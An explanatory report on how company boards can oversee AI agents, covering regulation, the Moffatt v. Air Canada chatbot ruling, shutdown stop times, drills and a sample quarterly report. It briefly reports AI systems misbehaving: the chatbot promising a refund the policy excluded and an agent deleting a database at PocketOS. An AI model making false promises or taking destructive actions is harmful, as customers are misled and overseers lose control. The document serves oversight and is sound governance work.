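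In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and have independent experts challenge them. The regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026, but excluded generative and agentic AI from the new version because the technology is changing so fast. A bank's general duty to manage its risks still covers agents, but the bank has to work out the details itself.

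In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover AI agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee that risk, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate how much each use matters, and apply controls throughout the AI's life. MAS already expects financial firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions.

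CPS 230, the operational risk standard from Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, took effect in July 2025 and makes the board ultimately accountable for operational risk. The board must approve a limit on how long each critical operation may be disrupted, and the firm must test its continuity plan at least once a year. A separate law makes named executives accountable for parts of the business.

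That limit is the time the firm has to restore a service. Stop time is how quickly it can halt one that is doing harm. A bank's refund desk needs both. If the bank can tolerate a day without refunds and must stop a faulty agent within 30 minutes, its clerks have a day to take over after the stop. A board that approves only the limit for restoring service may encourage staff to keep a faulty agent running so that the service stays available.

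### When a chatbot makes a promise

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

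Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

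The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was tiny. But the refund agent could make a similar mistake a thousand times in one night by promising customers refunds that the policy excludes. Stopping the payments wouldn't cancel the promises, so the shutdown procedure also blocks the agent's email. Standard wording for the agent's decisions also reduces the risk.

California later wrote a similar principle into law. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. Moffatt's case also leaves companies room to defend themselves, because the tribunal based its decision on a lack of reasonable care. Neither the law nor the decision settles what should happen when a company was careful and its agent still did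 something nobody expected.

### Does unpredictability break the rules?

Reed and colleagues argue that agents strain regulation because its rules assume that people can foresee and control the risks of their work. An agent chooses its own way to reach a goal, so its deployer can't predict every action. The deployer also can't rely on the agent's explanation afterwards.

Knowledge and control are also spread across several companies. The model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how the retailer will use it. The platform vendor adapts the model with only partial knowledge of both. The retailer understands refunds but may never hear about a fault the developer has already found. The combined system may fail even if each company acts reasonably, yet most regulation puts responsibility on the company at the end of the chain.

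Reed and colleagues also see a perverse incentive for companies to monitor their agents less closely, because close monitoring creates evidence that a company knew about a problem, and without it the company can plead ignorance. The Boeing decision reduces that incentive for directors in Delaware, because the court refused to treat detailed reporting as evidence against them. But the decision concerned directors' personal liability, and a regulator might still use the same reporting against the company.

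The opposing view is that existing law already copes with unpredictable agents. Employers are responsible for what their employees do, even though they can't read their thoughts, and neither Air Canada nor the Dutch tax authority escaped responsibility by blaming the machine. A company can also foresee the kind of harm an agent might cause without foreseeing each action. The retailer can't know which claims its agent will get wrong, but it knows that some refunds will be wrong and that the agent might misread a whole class of claims overnight. Even if it can't control the agent's reasoning, it can limit the losses with a payout cap and a tested way to stop the agent.

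That reply is persuasive for the refund desk, where the possible harms are familiar and the retailer holds the payment key. It is weaker when the fault lies in a model that the deployer can't inspect, or when agents at many companies fail together because they share a model. No single deployer can see or prevent a failure like that, and making each one pay for its own losses gives the model's developer little reason to fix the cause.

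Reed and colleagues also want to keep the existing rules. They conclude that the basic tools of regulation still work, but regulators should extend them to suppliers, require companies to share more information and supervise agents while they run. Microsoft helped fund their research, though their proposal to regulate suppliers would probably add to the company's obligations.

They also suggest judging an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Courts could apply that test using evidence from people who do the same work, but it could miss the main danger at the refund desk. Suppose clerks wrongly pay 2% of claims and the agent wrongly pays 1%. The agent does better on an ordinary day, but one fault that runs all weekend could cost €460,800, far more than a single confused clerk could pay out. A fair comparison would include both how often mistakes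 happen and how large a mistake can grow before someone stops it.

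## What the board should ask and what counts as an answer

Directors can ask how long a shutdown takes and judge the answer, even though they can't time one themselves. The four questions about the refund agent also work for a whole company if the board insists on numbers, dates and the records behind them. The strong answers below are what directors of the retailer would hope to hear in October 2027, when the retailer has 120 agents. Eighteen of those are "high-impact", meaning they can pay, delete or publish.

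| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Evidence to request | If management doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns each agent? | "IT keeps a list." | "117 of the 120 have an owner who accepted the role in writing. The other three stay off until they have one." | The registry and its latest comparison with what is running | Ask for a full list within a week. Agents without an owner can't pay, delete or publish until someone accepts the role. |
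| How fast can we stop one? | "We'd just turn it off." | "The refund agent took 22 minutes on 14 September: 11 to detect the fault, seven to decide and four to stop it. The limit is 30." | The payment system's own record of the first and last wrong refund | Assume a fault would run all weekend, and ask what that would cost. |
| Has anyone tested the shutdown? | "It's in the incident plan." | "17 of the 18 high-impact agents passed a live drill in the past six months. The other failed on 2 September and can only make recommendations until it passes." | The report on the last failed drill and a list of every drill started | Set a date for a drill within a month. Until then, give the shutdown no credit in the risk estimate. |
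| Who accepted the remaining risk? | "The risk team is comfortable." | "Helen Marsh accepted €38,000 a year for the European refund desk, until 31 January 2028. No agent is working past its expiry date." | The signed record and the test results it relies on | Find out who has the authority to sign. Until that person does, the agent can only make recommendations. |

"We don't know, but we'll measure it on the 20th" is a better answer than a confident guess.

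*The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* gives bank directors similar advice on spotting weak answers. Its author, Sultan Meghji, runs the company Frontier Foundry and was chief innovation officer of the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits. He says that if managers need more than a week to produce an inventory of AI systems, or are "still cataloging", the board has found its biggest risk. "We'd turn it off" is also a weak answer, because it doesn't explain how anyone would know when to do so. Meghji also suggests asking management to reconstruct a single decision from the day before. At the retailer, a director could pick one refund and ask which version of the model approved it, what information it had and whether a clerk reviewed it.

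### A one-page report on 120 agents

Suppose the directors instead receive this report for the quarter ended 30 September 2027. Its summary reads, "Status green. 95% of agents have an owner, and 94% of those drilled passed."

| | High-impact | Medium | Low | All | All, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live agents | 18 | 42 | 60 | 120 | 104 |
| Have an owner who accepted the role | 15 | 41 | 58 | 114 (95%) | 97 (93%) |
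| Had a shutdown drill in the past six months | 12 | 30 | 54 | 96 (80%) | 81 (78%) |
| Passed the latest drill | 8 | 28 | 54 | 90 (94% of those drilled) | 75 (93%) |
| Still working after their risk acceptance expired | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Slowest stop in a drill | 71 minutes | 25 minutes | 12 minutes | 71 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Serious incidents | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

- **Changes:** The retailer launched 17 agents with approval, found five running without it and retired six.
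- **Expected loss:** €410,000 a year on average for all agents, against a board limit of €500,000.
- **Largest loss if one shared model fails:** €920,000, against a limit of €1 million.

The summary is accurate, and all the percentages for ownership and drills have improved. But most of the agents are low-impact and easy to stop, so a director should start with the high-impact column. Of the 18 high-impact agents, eight have passed a drill, four have failed, and six have not been drilled. The 94% leaves out those six. The company therefore has no good evidence that it can stop ten of its high-impact agents in time.

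The previous report, three months earlier, listed ten high-impact agents, eight of which had passed. The retailer has since added eight more high-impact agents without increasing the number it has shown it can stop.

The director should then ask for the agents' names, because the table doesn't show whether the same agents appear in more than one count. Three high-impact agents have no owner, ten haven't passed a drill and four have expired acceptances. These could be 17 different agents, or one agent could have all three problems.

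Suppose the list shows one such agent, which sets prices on the retailer's website. Its owner left in July, and its acceptance expired on the 31st. The payment system refuses agents with expired acceptances, but the website has no such check. If the agent priced a €500 television at €5, thousands of people might order one before anyone noticed. The board should ask management to limit the agent to recommending prices from that day, and to give a date by which the website will check for expired acceptances.

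The director should also ask whether the €410,000 estimate assumes that the ten unproven shutdowns work. If it does, the true figure may exceed the board's limit.

### Who receives the report, and when

The full board should set the risk tolerance and approve the maximum stop times for high-impact agents. A board committee can read the report every quarter and send it to the full board with comments at least twice a year.

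PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) leaves AI strategy to the full board and gives AI risk to the audit committee. That would suit the retailer, whose internal auditors already report to that committee. Corporate Board Member's *Beyond The Sandbox* points out that audit committees already have a heavy workload, and suggests considering a technology committee where AI is critical to the company. According to *Questions for Boards on Emerging Technologies* (2026), only 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 10% in 2018, and most companies have expanded an existing committee's responsibilities instead. A technology committee that also promotes AI spending shouldn't be the only committee told about failed drills.

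Almost half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned AI oversight to a specific committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026).

Some news can't wait for the next meeting. The retailer could require managers to call the committee's chair within 24 hours if:

- staff fail to stop a high-impact agent within its time limit, in a real incident or a live drill;
- one event costs more than €100,000, the largest single loss the chief operating officer may accept;
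- an agent exposes customers' personal data or puts someone in danger;
- a high-impact agent turns up that isn't in the registry;
- someone restarts an agent without the required approval.

Managers should call even if they don't know the cause yet.

### Getting a view that doesn't come from management

Managers choose what goes into the report, so directors need other sources. Internal audit is the most obvious one, provided the auditors can meet the committee without managers present. The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) recommends that boards oversee the sampling of agents' live decisions, and that internal audit treat agents as a governance matter, not purely an IT one. At the retailer, the auditors could recheck 50 random refunds each quarter and report the result directly to the committee.

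The Australian Institute of Company Directors suggests in *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) that larger organisations can also bring in an outside expert from time to time, but it warns against relying on such experts too much. A board should also avoid hiring the same firm both to find faults and to fix them.

Other companies' accidents are an easy source of questions for a board. In a panel discussion published as McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, Guy Gecht, chair of Logitech's board, recalls a faulty software update that caused a worldwide IT outage in 2024. Gecht asked colleagues at two companies how they could avoid the same thing, which led to a review of their crisis plans. The retailer's directors could ask which of its agents could delete a database in nine seconds, as an agent did at PocketOS.

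Jørgensen (2026) argues in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that AI is making boards less dependent on what executives choose to show them. A director could have a model compare the raw drill records with the board report. Jørgensen's claim should be treated with some caution because Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells software to boards. The model could compare only the records it was given, so they should come from internal audit.

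### What surveys show about boards

More boards discuss AI than set metrics for reporting on it. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* by NACD, the US association of corporate directors, more than 62% of directors said they set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. Of the 146 who reported what their boards had done about it, 27% said their boards had added AI to committee charters, and only 6% said their boards had set metrics for management's reports.

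A year later, directors were still unhappy with their information. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of US public companies, only 18% gave a rating of good or excellent to the information they received linking AI's results, risks and business performance. Although 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills, 27% considered specialised expertise very important when choosing a new director, compared with 81% for cultural fit. PwC advises boards on AI, so it benefits if directors feel unprepared, but directors have little reason to exaggerate how much they don't know.

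AI incidents seem to reach senior people often. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Eight in ten said that an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, and 40% of those organisations changed their AI policy or framework in response. The eight-in-ten figure doesn't show how many boards were told, because it also counts incidents that went no further than the chief information officer. It covers data leaks and bad decisions as well as agent failures.

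In the same survey, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Respondents disagreed about who answers for harm done by an agent, and only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. Just 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of what gaps in their AI governance could cost.

IBM (2026) also surveyed 2,000 executives responsible for technology decisions between January and April. Their organisations had an average of 54 AI agent incidents in a year, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. A board can't hear about each incident when there is about one a week, so it needs triggers like those above. The average may overstate what is typical, because IBM sells AI governance software and a few organisations with very many incidents could have raised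 the figure.

### What the published lists leave out

Directors can choose from many published lists of questions about agents. DeLoach's *What Boards & Executives Need to Know (and Ask) About Agentic AI* (2025) has 11, mostly about strategy, staff and customers. EY's *How should boards respond when their AI has a 'heartbeat'* (2026) instead lists five controls that a named executive should demonstrate within 90 days. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) has 13 numbered questions and several more in the text. The table compares these with the lists from PwC, the Governance Institute of Australia, Meghji, and Evans and colleagues.

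| List | What the author or publisher sells | An owner for each agent | A way to stop agents | A tested stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLoach, October 2025 | Consulting, through Protiviti | Partly: who is accountable for agents' performance | No | No |
| EY, February 2026 | Audit and consulting | Partly: an executive for the controls | Yes | Partly: a rehearsed incident plan |
| Evans and colleagues, April 2026 | Legal and AI advice | Partly: an executive for AI as a whole | Yes | Yes |
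| Governance Institute of Australia, May 2026 | Membership and training; a law firm co-sponsored the chapter | Yes | No | No |
| PwC, August 2026 | Audit and consulting | Partly: who owns models and agents, but not as a listed question | No | No |
| KPMG, 2026 | Audit and consulting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meghji, undated | Technology, through Frontier Foundry | No | Yes, in stages | No |

Most of the lists also include questions about where the company uses AI, whether vendors' products contain it and whether staff have the right skills. These are useful, and the first two help a company find agents it doesn't know about. But none of the seven lists covers who signed to accept the remaining risk, when that acceptance expires or what the measured stop time is. Meghji comes close on stop time by asking what happens in the first hour after someone finds a problem.

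The Governance Institute of Australia recommends kill switches in its guide but leaves them out of the guide's questions for boards. PwC suggests reporting the share of high-risk systems that pass their tests. This is a good start, but a system can pass accuracy tests even if nobody has ever tried to stop it.

Commercial interests may explain some of this. A broad question about strategy or readiness can lead to a large consulting project, whereas a company can run its first shutdown drill with its own staff. However, KPMG asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown. That question is reasonable even though KPMG sells assurance on AI, and a director could improve it by adding "on what date, and how long did it take?"

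People with less to sell also ask about stopping agents. In *Questions Boards Should Ask Management on Agentic AI*, Betsy Atkins, a company director, asks where the kill switch is. In *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have* (2026), Jamie Norton, security chief at Australia's corporate regulator and vice chair of ISACA's board, asks who can stop a system and how quickly.

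### How deep should a board go?

Some directors would consider stop times a matter for management. "The board's role is not to manage AI," Gecht said on the panel that McKinsey published. Directors work part-time and few are engineers. Discussing payment keys leaves them less time for strategy, and managers may treat the board's approval as a substitute for their own judgement. A board that has approved the details of a shutdown procedure is also poorly placed to criticise it when it fails.

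Others reply that a shutdown nobody has tested leaves the company with more risk than the board agreed to. The consultancy Bain writes that "an untested stop-and-rollback is not a control; at best, it's a hope." The law firm Fenwick argues in *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) that directors have a duty to monitor AI governance, particularly where AI is a "mission-critical risk".

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gecht also wants clear guardrails "where failure is unacceptable", and Evans and colleagues want companies to test the shutdown, though they say boards needn't master the mechanics of agents. Neither side says whether the result of a drill counts as mechanics. It doesn't, because a director can understand "71 minutes against a limit of 30" without knowing how the switch works.

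The board should therefore see the results for every high-impact agent and leave the method to management. It can use its limits to decide when to look more closely. At the retailer, only the board may accept a possible loss of more than €1 million, so it should read the full drill report for any agent that could lose that much if the shutdown failed. It should also read the full report for any agent that fails two drills in a row, because management's fix after the first failure hasn't worked.

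### When the numbers become the goal

Once managers know the four questions, they can prepare answers that sound strong. Some of the most effective ways to improve the report don't make any agent safer:

- **Adding easy agents.** If the retailer registered 60 more read-only agents, all with owners, the share with an owner would rise from 95% to 97%. Three high-impact agents would still have none.
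- **Changing the categories.** If managers reclassified the ten high-impact agents without a passed drill as "medium", the share of high-impact agents that had passed would jump from 44% to 100%.
- **Starting the clock late.** Managers could measure stop times from the alert instead of the first wrong action.
- **Renewing in bulk.** Someone could extend all seven expired acceptances on the last day of the quarter without looking at any new evidence.

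Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. A manager whose bonus depends on the pass rate will naturally choose the easier drill.

The retailer can make these tricks harder by classifying an agent as high-impact whenever its tools let it pay, delete or publish, rather than relying on anyone's opinion. The report should include counts as well as percentages and list every agent that has moved to a lower category. The board should keep drill results out of bonuses and treat a promptly reported drill failure as good news, or it will stop hearing about failures.

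Deneen DeFiore, the security chief of United Airlines, argued on the same panel that companies will need to revisit AI risks weekly or even daily. DeFiore thinks this would make staff more likely to accept these reviews as a normal part of their job rather than a box to check before a board meeting.

A director could also make the board's questions less predictable by picking three high-impact agents at random at each meeting and asking for each one's registry entry, last drill report and signed acceptance. Based on the October report's figures, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the three hasn't passed a drill. The check takes about half an hour, and managers can prepare for it only by keeping the records of all 18 agents in order.
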